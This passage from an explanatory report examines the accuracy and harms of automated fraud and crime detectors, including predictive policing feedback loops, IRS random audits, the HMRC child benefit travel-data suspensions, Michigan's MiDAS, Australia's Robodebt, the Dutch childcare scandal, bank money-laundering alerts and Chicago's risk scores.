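*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out when the feedback runs away. Its model has one police officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn with red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

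If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The officer never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols, even though the officer records every discovery honestly. Matching patrols to crime would give it 52% of them.

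The runaway occurs when the only data are crimes officers discover themselves and higher past counts bring more patrols. Residents' reports weaken it because they come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the second neighbourhood about 54% of the patrols, which is still slightly wrong. Real reporting is more uneven, so the error could be larger.

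Old records can be a very misleading starting point. In the Oakland data, one area had 87 times as many recorded drug incidents as another (609 versus 7), but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more often. Suppose officers spend 900 days in one area and 100 in another, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves 9 in each, which matches the equal crime rates. In simulations with this correction, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the right rates but remained noisy.

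Dividing the crimes found by the days spent looking would also show equal rates, which is a good reason to record searches that find nothing. Neither method helps with places that nobody visits, or with crimes that officers notice more easily in one area than another. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not follow actual crime.

### Random audits

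The IRS can find out what its detectors miss through its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. Traditionally, the program has sorted returns into groups by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then drawn at random within each group. Since the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers, including those its software would not have flagged.

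These audits are expensive, and many of the people audited have done nothing wrong. The audits made up about 2% of all audited returns for tax year 2014. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the annual sample shrank from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to 14,200 in 2015 and about 4,000 in 2021, as resources declined. The number of EITC returns in the sample fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. In a simple random sample, that drop would widen the margin of error on a 25% error rate from about 1.7 percentage points to 3.8.

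The newer samples are also less random. In 2021 the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that an AI model had formed, so every return still had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because a model predicted that auditing them would produce large changes in tax. Those audits may recover more money, but they can't show what the model misses.

The agency's workforce then fell by about 25% in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. Its chief executive has told lawmakers that technology is helping it target audits more efficiently (NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026)). Higher revenue per audit would support that claim, but only random audits can show how much evasion the targeting misses. Random audits require the same scarce auditors as targeted ones.

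Even random audits miss some errors. The IRS adjusts its audit results for errors that examiners probably failed to detect, which raises its estimate of the tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Nearly half of the estimate comes from this statistical correction.

### Who gets audited depends on the goal

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 random audits to study how the IRS chooses whom to audit. The agency does not record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses and checked the method against voter records. For tax year 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

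The IRS's ordinary audits could not explain the gap, because they reveal errors only on the returns the agency selected. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other selection rules, each choosing the same share of EITC claimants. Some rules used the errors that the random audits had found, as if the agency had known about them in advance, and others used a model's predictions.

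| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect foresight | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underpayment, perfect foresight | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what counts as a target. The IRS's main selection program looked for people who claimed credits they were not entitled to, often because a child on the return did not meet the rules. Such errors were more common among Black claimants. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Prediction errors widened the gap. When the goal was to find overclaimed credits, the model selected more Black claimants than it would have with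 perfect predictions. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

Selecting returns for total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits would make audits more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. With a fixed budget, the IRS would therefore have to audit fewer people. But the returns selected by the model for total underpayment had an average of $10,164 in unreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those selected for overclaimed credits, so the extra revenue would far exceed the extra cost.

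The IRS has since introduced a new scoring model, and it cut new EITC audits by 53% between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). It also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one group of returns whose make-up changed during the filing season (Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024)). But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS says that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk. To check whether they do, it needs to know how common errors are in each group, which will be harder with fewer than 500 random EITC audits a year.

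### What other agencies can do

A benefits office could copy the IRS and check a random sample of unflagged claimants. At setting B, the 400 missed fraudsters are among 998,401 unflagged people, or about one in 2,500. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 40, enough to estimate the total at between 290 and 550, but checking it would take ten people a year at ten minutes a file.

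Sampling just below the threshold takes much less work. The 9,291 people between settings A and B include 300 of the missed fraudsters. Checking 1,000 people from this group at random would find about 32 fraudsters, which would put the marginal precision at roughly 2% to 4%. The office needs that figure to decide whether to lower the threshold. It should still sample a few people from further down, since some fraudsters may look entirely ordinary. Random checks are acceptable when they mean reading a file or perhaps auditing a tax return, but nobody could justify arresting or bombing a random sample of people to measure a detector's misses.

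A silent trial avoids that problem. The detector scores everyone, but staff work as before without seeing the scores, so its flags cannot influence the outcomes. Later, the agency compares the scores with the cases that have come to light. This works well for card fraud, because customers report payments they did not make, but badly for smuggling, because a successful smuggler never appears in the records. During the trial, the agency also fails to prevent harm that it could have prevented by acting on the scores.

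Blind second review tests the people who confirm the flags. The office mixes flagged and unflagged files, removes the scores, and gives the files to reviewers who don't know which were flagged. Suppose the reviewers find fraud in 5% of the unflagged files, where the true rate is almost zero. They are probably making the same mistake with innocent people on the flagged list. At setting A, that would add about 500 false confirmations to 900 real ones and raise apparent precision from 8% to 13%. The method requires a second reading of every sampled file, and some disagreements will remain unresolved. According to GAO, two groups of IRS examiners who independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million generally identified different problems.

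All these methods depend on a log of every nomination, with its score, the threshold in force, the action taken, the outcome and the evidence for it. Without the log, failed searches tend to disappear from the data. Keeping it takes staff time and creates a lasting record of innocent people, so the office should remove names once it no longer needs them.

### The figures to publish

Agencies often argue that publishing details would help offenders avoid detection. This is a fair reason to keep selection rules secret but a much weaker one for withholding totals, because a fraudster who learns that 38% of flags were correct still doesn't know what triggers one. The IRS restricted what Elzayn and colleagues could disclose about its selection rules. Operators often omit important totals as well. Germany's passenger unit does not publish how many behaviour-pattern cases survived review, and OpenAI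 has not published the denominators needed to judge its reports of users to the police.

For each detector and each type of action, an operator should publish at least these figures for a stated period:

- how many different people it flagged;
- how many of them it confirmed as targets, what counted as a target, and what evidence other than the flag confirmed it;
- how many it cleared;
- how many cases remain unresolved, including those where the person never replied or nobody checked.

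If an office publishes the outcomes of its flags, outsiders can calculate a range for precision, the share of flagged people who are targets. If it flags 1,599 people, confirms 500 as targets, clears 799 and leaves 300 unresolved, precision is between 31% and 50%, depending on how many of the unresolved people are targets. To estimate the base rate and both error rates, outsiders also need to know how many people the office scored, how many unflagged people it checked at random, how it chose them, and how many of them were targets.

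## What happened when fraud detectors flagged claimants and bank customers?

In autumn 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 families because flight records suggested they had moved abroad. Most still lived in the UK. HMRC had tried the method on a smaller group the year before with better results, and auditors have since published the figures for both, so readers can see what changed.

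### Child benefit and the missing return flights

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after HMRC approves a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16, so it can keep paying a parent who emigrated years earlier. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC loses about £270 million a year to Child Benefit fraud and error, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, and unreported moves abroad are among the most common causes.

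The Home Office holds passenger details that airlines send before each flight. It compared these with HMRC's list of claimants and flagged anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The records show who intended to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip looks the same as someone who left. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry seems never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

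HMRC tested the rule in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, of which HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records wages and the tax that employers deduct from them, and dropped the cases of people who had kept working in the UK. That left 3,656 people. HMRC suspended their payments, asked them to prove they lived in the UK, and eventually judged 61% of them ineligible. Its other child benefit checks had a success rate of about 50%.

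Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough base rate. HMRC found 2,245 ineligible claimants among the 200,000, or 1.1%, and the travel data wrongly matched about 1% of everyone else. Setting A in the running example has the same false positive rate, but its precision is only 8%, compared with 54% for the travel data even before the employment check. The difference is mainly because emigrants were more than ten times as common among the claimants as targets are in the example.

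The pilot's success rate is uncertain. HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, so some of the 2,245 may have been eligible parents who missed a letter. Early results also looked better than the final ones. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* gave 933 eligible people among the 3,656, but the final count was 1,411. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility.

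### How HMRC loosened the rule

HMRC planned to run the full scheme with experienced tax credits staff. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, who could not do the employment check because reading PAYE records takes judgement. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check from the start of the process to the end. The National Audit Office found that nobody had formally assessed the risk or had clear responsibility for approving the change.

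A second change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout looked back five years. The share of claimants matched stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun. The rollout could flag a parent who had spent four months abroad in 2021, although an absence that old is weak evidence of where someone lives today. Some families came under suspicion over absences that had ended before their child was born.

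As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The family then had a month to prove that it lived in the UK, with evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a summary from a doctor. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot.

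| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Removed by an employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Altogether, 59% of the families in the rollout were either confirmed as eligible or removed by the employment check. HMRC brought back a simpler form of that check once complaints began.

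Dropping a check works like lowering a threshold. In the pilot, people lost their payments only if they seemed to have been away for a long time and had no continuing job in the UK. In the rollout, the apparent absence was enough, so the list included everyone the old rule would have flagged, plus people it would have left out.

Lowering a threshold normally catches some extra targets. Here the extra group was roughly the 5,327 people whom the restored check removed. Its marginal precision was close to zero, though perhaps not exactly zero, because the simpler check favoured claimants and could have cleared a few emigrants who still drew a British salary. Without this group, HMRC would have suspended 18,467 claims, of which 49% were ineligible. The missing check therefore explains about half of the fall in the ineligible share from 61% in the pilot to 38%.

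HMRC attributes the fall to its separate decision to let worried families confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. That probably let some ineligible people through. The longer look-back may also have contributed, but the published figures do not separate its effect.

### Errors that no threshold would fix

Many of the wrong suspensions came from bad records. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes a mother who missed a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and another whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, was told she had moved to Spain, though she has never been there and has no passport. She thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment didn't arrive.

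Requiring a longer absence would not have protected these families. If the return flight is missing from the records, or the outward flight never happened, the person's apparent absence grows every week. A cut-off of six months instead of 12 weeks would have spared people who really had spent four months abroad, but would still have flagged the woman with sepsis.

A rule can perform badly where its data have a gap, as one did in Northern Ireland. Many residents fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports that HMRC sent enquiries to 826 people there and found 82 ineligible. Precision was 10%, compared with 39% across the whole rollout.

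### The savings and the families

Based on the pilot, HMRC expected to save £366 million over five years. It forecast that this work and some smaller schemes would together return about £14 for every pound spent, while the government usually expects at least £3 from such work. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year.

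The 14:1 ratio compares fraud and error prevented with the government's own spending, so it leaves out what families lost. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, and a two-month suspension withholds about £390. HMRC later paid the arrears, but that did not help families buy food or pay rent in the meantime. It had finished 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, though it could not tell the auditors the average wait. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites the low figure as a sign of few complaints, but families had to show financial loss or distress to get any compensation.

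When HMRC dropped the employment check, it suspended 5,327 more families and saved almost nothing, so even a small harm to each of them was too much. The overall saving was about £4,200 for each eligible family wrongly suspended (£60 million divided by 14,156 families). Many people would accept that if the harm was a few anxious weeks and a long form, but the average doesn't show how little HMRC gained by dropping the check.

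#### A success rate that kept changing

While the cases were open, nobody could tell how well the scheme was working. HMRC had confirmed 14,994 families as eligible and 1,019 as ineligible by the end of November 2025, with 7,781 still undecided, according to a minister's answer reported by The Detail. The article says 4.3% were found to be claiming wrongly, but that figure counts every undecided family as eligible. HMRC had internally forecast a final figure of 64%.

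Both early figures were far off. HMRC later found that it had undercounted ineligible claims. In Marks's revised table, ineligible people made up 8% of closed cases in November, 41% in February and 39% in July 2026. Eligible families could often clear themselves with a phone call, while HMRC took until January or February to decide most of the other cases. Early precision figures from any scheme of this kind will mislead if innocent people's cases close faster than the rest.

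### Fifty cases a week

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August 2025, then quickly increased the number from mid-September. By the time the one-month deadline passed for the first large batch, it had opened more than 13,000. It realised around mid-October that something was wrong, but it opened its largest weekly batch, 5,240 enquiries, in the week beginning 20 October. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

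The scheme restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week. The cap limited how many families a mistake could hurt before HMRC found it, though it did not make individual flags more accurate. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

HMRC also changed its process so that staff do the employment check first and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. It leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland, and parents whose absence ended before the child was born. Families have a month to answer before they lose any money, and must provide two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Detail points out that the employment check still does not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most of the cases.

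By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process, so it must have been opening well over 100 a week. It had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. That is better than 39%, but the first rollout suggests that the earliest closures are an unreliable guide.

In his September letter, Marks told MPs that the scheme had moved into normal operation, that HMRC now expected to save less than the £350 million it had announced, and that it was working with the Home Office to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to extend the period over which they look for absences, this time deliberately and with a safeguard for children born later. A longer period will find more emigrants, but making up the missing savings is a poor reason to choose it. HMRC could first test the longer period on a few hundred people and measure how many of the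 extra flags are right. The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, has opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

### Michigan and Australia: averages treated as earnings

HMRC's rule was crude but legal, and it targeted a real problem. Two earlier systems, in Michigan and Australia, relied on a faulty calculation.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had paid them. Employers often gave only a quarterly total, which MiDAS divided equally among the 13 weeks, according to an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

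Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her earnings evenly over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $3,500. Raising the threshold to flag only the largest discrepancies would not help her, because the false discrepancy grows with what she earned before losing her job.

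Once MiDAS had flagged a claimant, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply. No official had examined the accusation, and the claimant had to disprove it. Some answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The state could then seize tax refunds and part of the claimant's wages. Michigan's penalties were four times the sum in dispute, the highest in the United States, according to Government Technology.

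Michigan stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
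| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Reversals totaled about 44,000, or 70% of the cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure of 93%, which came from the first 22,427 cases reviewed. The investigators seem to have helped, though the cases referred to them may have been stronger to begin with. They still got 44% wrong, often because they relied on the same averaged wages as the software and so had no new evidence. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account of the cases that staff had handled, attributes 72% of the reversals to averaged wages.

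According to the agency's final account, most reversals of fraud findings involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS might therefore have had tolerable precision as a detector of overpayments, but it was a very bad detector of fraud, which the penalties depended on.

Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency took people's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, the system calculated a debt from the average. The number of discrepancies pursued rose from about 20,000 a year, when staff looked into them, to about 20,000 a week under the automated scheme.

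The government's lawyers had advised in 2014 that social security law did not allow debts based on averages, and in 2019 the government conceded the point in court. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, so the legal error rate for those debts was 100%. Nobody knows how many of these people had actually been overpaid, because the agency never obtained the fortnightly figures needed to work it out.

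### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, the worst damage came from what officials did after people were flagged. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, a computer model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this was discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

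Parents then had to document their childcare costs and show that they had paid their own share. For years the tax authority, with the approval of the highest administrative court, read the law as requiring a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The court abandoned this reading in 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

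The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many of these parents came under suspicion in ways that didn't involve the model, and some had made small mistakes in their claims, so the figure is not a count of the model's false positives. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents for review, but under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent with one missing receipt would still have lost the whole benefit. The rule made the harm of a wrong flag so large that almost no level of precision could have justified it. The scandal is separate from SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court stopped in 2020.

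### Two checks that agencies gave up

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation before the city paid anything. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The builders trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality, gender and age. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the builders reweighted the training data to correct this.

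In 2023 the city ran Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 real applications. A flag led only to an investigation by a person, who had to establish that something was wrong. The applicant still had to open their finances to the city. The bias returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

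Part of the problem may be that the model was trained only on people caseworkers already suspected. But Amsterdam had decided in advance to compare the model with its own staff, and the city accepted the result. Few agencies run that comparison, and the 1,600 people in this one risked, at most, an unnecessary investigation.

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, began checking all benefit claims made by telephone for signs of fraud, holding each claim for three days while it did so. People whom the check flagged had to prove their identity in person at an office. According to internal documents that the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in May, the agency had checked more than 110,000 claims, flagged fewer than 1% of them, and found two with a high probability of fraud. Retirement claims were taking about 25% longer to process, and the agency dropped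 the blanket check.

If the software flagged as many as 1,100 people, its precision was about 0.2%. The main problem was the low base rate, perhaps one fraud in 55,000 claimants, rather than the data or the law. The two frauds found are a minimum, since some fraudsters may have escaped the check or been deterred by it. But the check delayed all 110,000 claimants, including those the software never flagged, and only a far higher number of frauds would have justified that delay.

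### Money-laundering alerts

Banks run the largest detectors of this kind, because the law in most countries requires them to look for money laundering and report what they suspect. Most of their software applies written rules. A rule might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits just below $10,000, the sum at which American banks must file a separate report, or an account where large sums arrive and leave again within a day. Banks divide their customers into groups, such as students and restaurants, and set a cut-off for each, because £20,000 in cash a week is normal for a restaurant but odd for a student.

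Bank staff tune a rule by sampling the alerts just above the cut-off and the transactions just below it, then moving the cut-off according to how many in each sample deserve a report. This measures precision near the cut-off, but only against the bank's own idea of what is suspicious, because banks seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money.

An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or passes it on, and some alerts lead to a suspicious activity report to the authorities. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, according to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The UK's National Crime Agency received about 860,000 in 2022–23.

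Official counts cover suspicious activity reports but not the alerts that precede them, so the best-known figures on alerts come from the banking industry. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, collected 2017 data from 19 of them. These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a known law enforcement inquiry. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities in Europe investigated about 10% of reports further.

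These shares understate how useful the reports are. The institute wants lighter rules, and a bank hears from the police only if they ask for more documents. Investigators can also search the database of past reports without telling anyone. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their investigators had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. A report may also go unread for years before it helps identify an accomplice. But none of this shows that the police needed 4.6 million reports, or how many of the reports were right.

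#### Why banks report so much

A bank has much more to lose from missing a launderer than from reporting an innocent customer. A wrong report takes some staff time, and American law protects the bank from being sued over it. Failing to report a launderer can lead to a fine, and in the UK an employee who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison. Suppose that a wrong report costs a bank $100 and a missed launderer costs it an average of $100,000, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever finds out. The cost ratio is then 1,000, and under the expected-cost rule the bank should report anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being a launderer.

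The fines are large enough to make such ratios plausible. In 2018 U.S. Bank agreed to pay $613 million after prosecutors found that it had capped its alerts to match its staffing. The bank had sampled transactions below the cut-off, found some that it should have reported, and stopped sampling. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left 92% of its transactions by value, or $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring over six years. Both failures were much more serious than a cut-off set slightly too high. But a compliance manager who reads about them has no comparable case of a bank fined for reporting too many customers, and will sensibly choose the lower cut-off.

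The bank's calculation leaves out most of the resulting harm. The police have to sort through the extra reports, and customers can lose their accounts. The law generally forbids the bank to tell a customer about a report, because a launderer would use the warning to move the money. So an innocent restaurant owner, unlike a UK child benefit claimant who received a letter, cannot produce the receipts that would explain the cash.

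In October 2025, US regulators made a small concession by telling banks that they do not have to document their reasons each time they decide not to file a report. That makes closing an alert less work but leaves the penalty for a missed case as high as before. To shift the threshold much further, the authorities would have to tell banks which reports were useful and count the useless ones against them.

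### The agencies' case for detectors

The fraud in these cases is real. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the UK government says that fraud and error cost the public sector billions of pounds a year, and that it expects a new law against them to bring in £2.1 billion over five years. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* records that the auditor again qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts because losses in child benefit were so high. Weak controls can also cost far more than a bad detector. Michigan may have paid as much as $8.5 billion to fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*, and its detection software was switched off for part of that time. It is unknown how much the software would have saved.

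Some detectors also do better than the methods they replace. HMRC's pilot had a higher success rate than its other child benefit checks. It outperformed checks on the old tax credits by a wider margin, as those had a success rate of about 40%. Even the first rollout would have roughly matched the other child benefit checks if HMRC had kept the employment check.

HMRC also argues that the alternative is to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly, whereas the travel data let it contact fewer than 2% of them. If a confirmation took 15 minutes, 6.9 million families would spend about 1.7 million hours on it. Each of the 14,156 eligible families in the rollout would have had to spend about 120 hours proving its case to match that total. The targeted search is clearly better on hours alone, but the comparison is much less favourable once it includes the suspended payments, since a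 routine confirmation takes no money from anyone who answers it. HMRC's new process keeps most of the advantage of targeting and avoids this harm by asking first and suspending payments only to families who do not reply.

Michigan adopted a similar arrangement after the pandemic. The governor ordered the agency to consistently use its anomaly detector, or something like it, to pick out claims for further review before payment. Unlike MiDAS, the detector is not used to decide who committed fraud.

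## What have police forces got from scoring people and matching faces?

Police forces use detectors to forecast crime and to recognise people they are already looking for. The forecasts have usually been wrong about the people and places they single out, while more than 99% of alerts from the London Metropolitan Police's face-matching cameras are correct. Both kinds of detector search for something rare, so the difference in accuracy must come from the strength of the evidence each uses.

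### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people it believed to be at very high risk of gun violence. A model built at the Illinois Institute of Technology produced the scores, and its first version used only people's links to murder victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who was later murdered, and a second-degree link if there was one more person in the chain. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

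Each district was to receive its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone with the maximum score. The threshold was therefore lower in quiet districts than in violent ones, and headquarters staff also changed some of the names. As a result, many people with high scores never made the list, which gave researchers a comparison group. For *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND Corporation evaluation, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, arrest record and past contact with police, and adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score.

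Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. Homicides in the city fell, but the fall had begun months before the list existed. The one clear difference was that police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting. That estimate rests on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects in the list, which was intended to prevent violence.

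The failure was partly due to how the police used the names. Commanders received almost no guidance, and the list went unmentioned in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at performance meetings. Most districts only told officers to make contact with listed people, whom they already met often. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence of what a serious prevention programme could have done.

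The predictions were also weak. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. So 0.7% of the people listed were killed, compared with about 0.4% of unlisted people with a link to a murder victim. Extending the list to everyone with a link would have covered 67 of the 405 victims, along with about 270 other people for each of those 67.

Counting people whom police recorded as shooting victims, as well as those arrested for a shooting, raises the hit rate to 6.8% (29 of the 426). The model's builders reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a much better result, but if officers choose suspects from the list, the forecast may have led to some of the arrests that appear to confirm it.

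#### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

Later versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Most of them were never on a list like the original one. Outsiders found it hard to tell how many people were on such a list. Upturn (2017), a research group that studied the released data, mentions guesses of 426, 1,400 and 30,000.

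The confusion arose partly because the scores had no single threshold, so each reader could decide what counted as high. Any officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers also wrote them into arrest reports. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified 16% as members. A driver arrested once for speeding could have a score, while someone who had been shot but never arrested had none.

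A score could help select someone for a home visit by police and social workers, after which prosecutors might bring harsher charges if police arrested that person again. The scores counted arrests even when no conviction followed. They were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble kept the old score. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, and the department ended the programme in November 2019.

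#### A better forecast, used to offer help

Newer work suggests the first list was a poor test of how well such forecasts can do. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months. Because the model predicts who will be shot rather than who will be arrested, officers cannot make its forecasts come true by watching the people on the list more closely.

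Even so, 435 of those 500 people were not shot. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them. A 13% chance of being shot would be a very poor reason to search someone's home. The UChicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021) describes a risk assessment with a different use, which is to help find men for READI Chicago, a programme that offers services to those at the highest risk of gun violence. The researchers do not give the police the data behind the predictions. A man wrongly selected can refuse the offer, though he may take a place that someone else needed more.

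### Forecasting places in Plainfield

Some forecasts identify places. Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software to direct police patrols. Such software is hard to check once police follow it, because a quiet night may mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol scared offenders away. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but hardly ever used it, so the city unintentionally ran something close to a silent trial.

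The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction covered one type of crime, one shift of nearly 12 hours and a box about 500 feet square. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. For burglary, 0.1% of predictions did. In total, the software's predictions matched 34 of the 336 reported incidents of the types it forecast.

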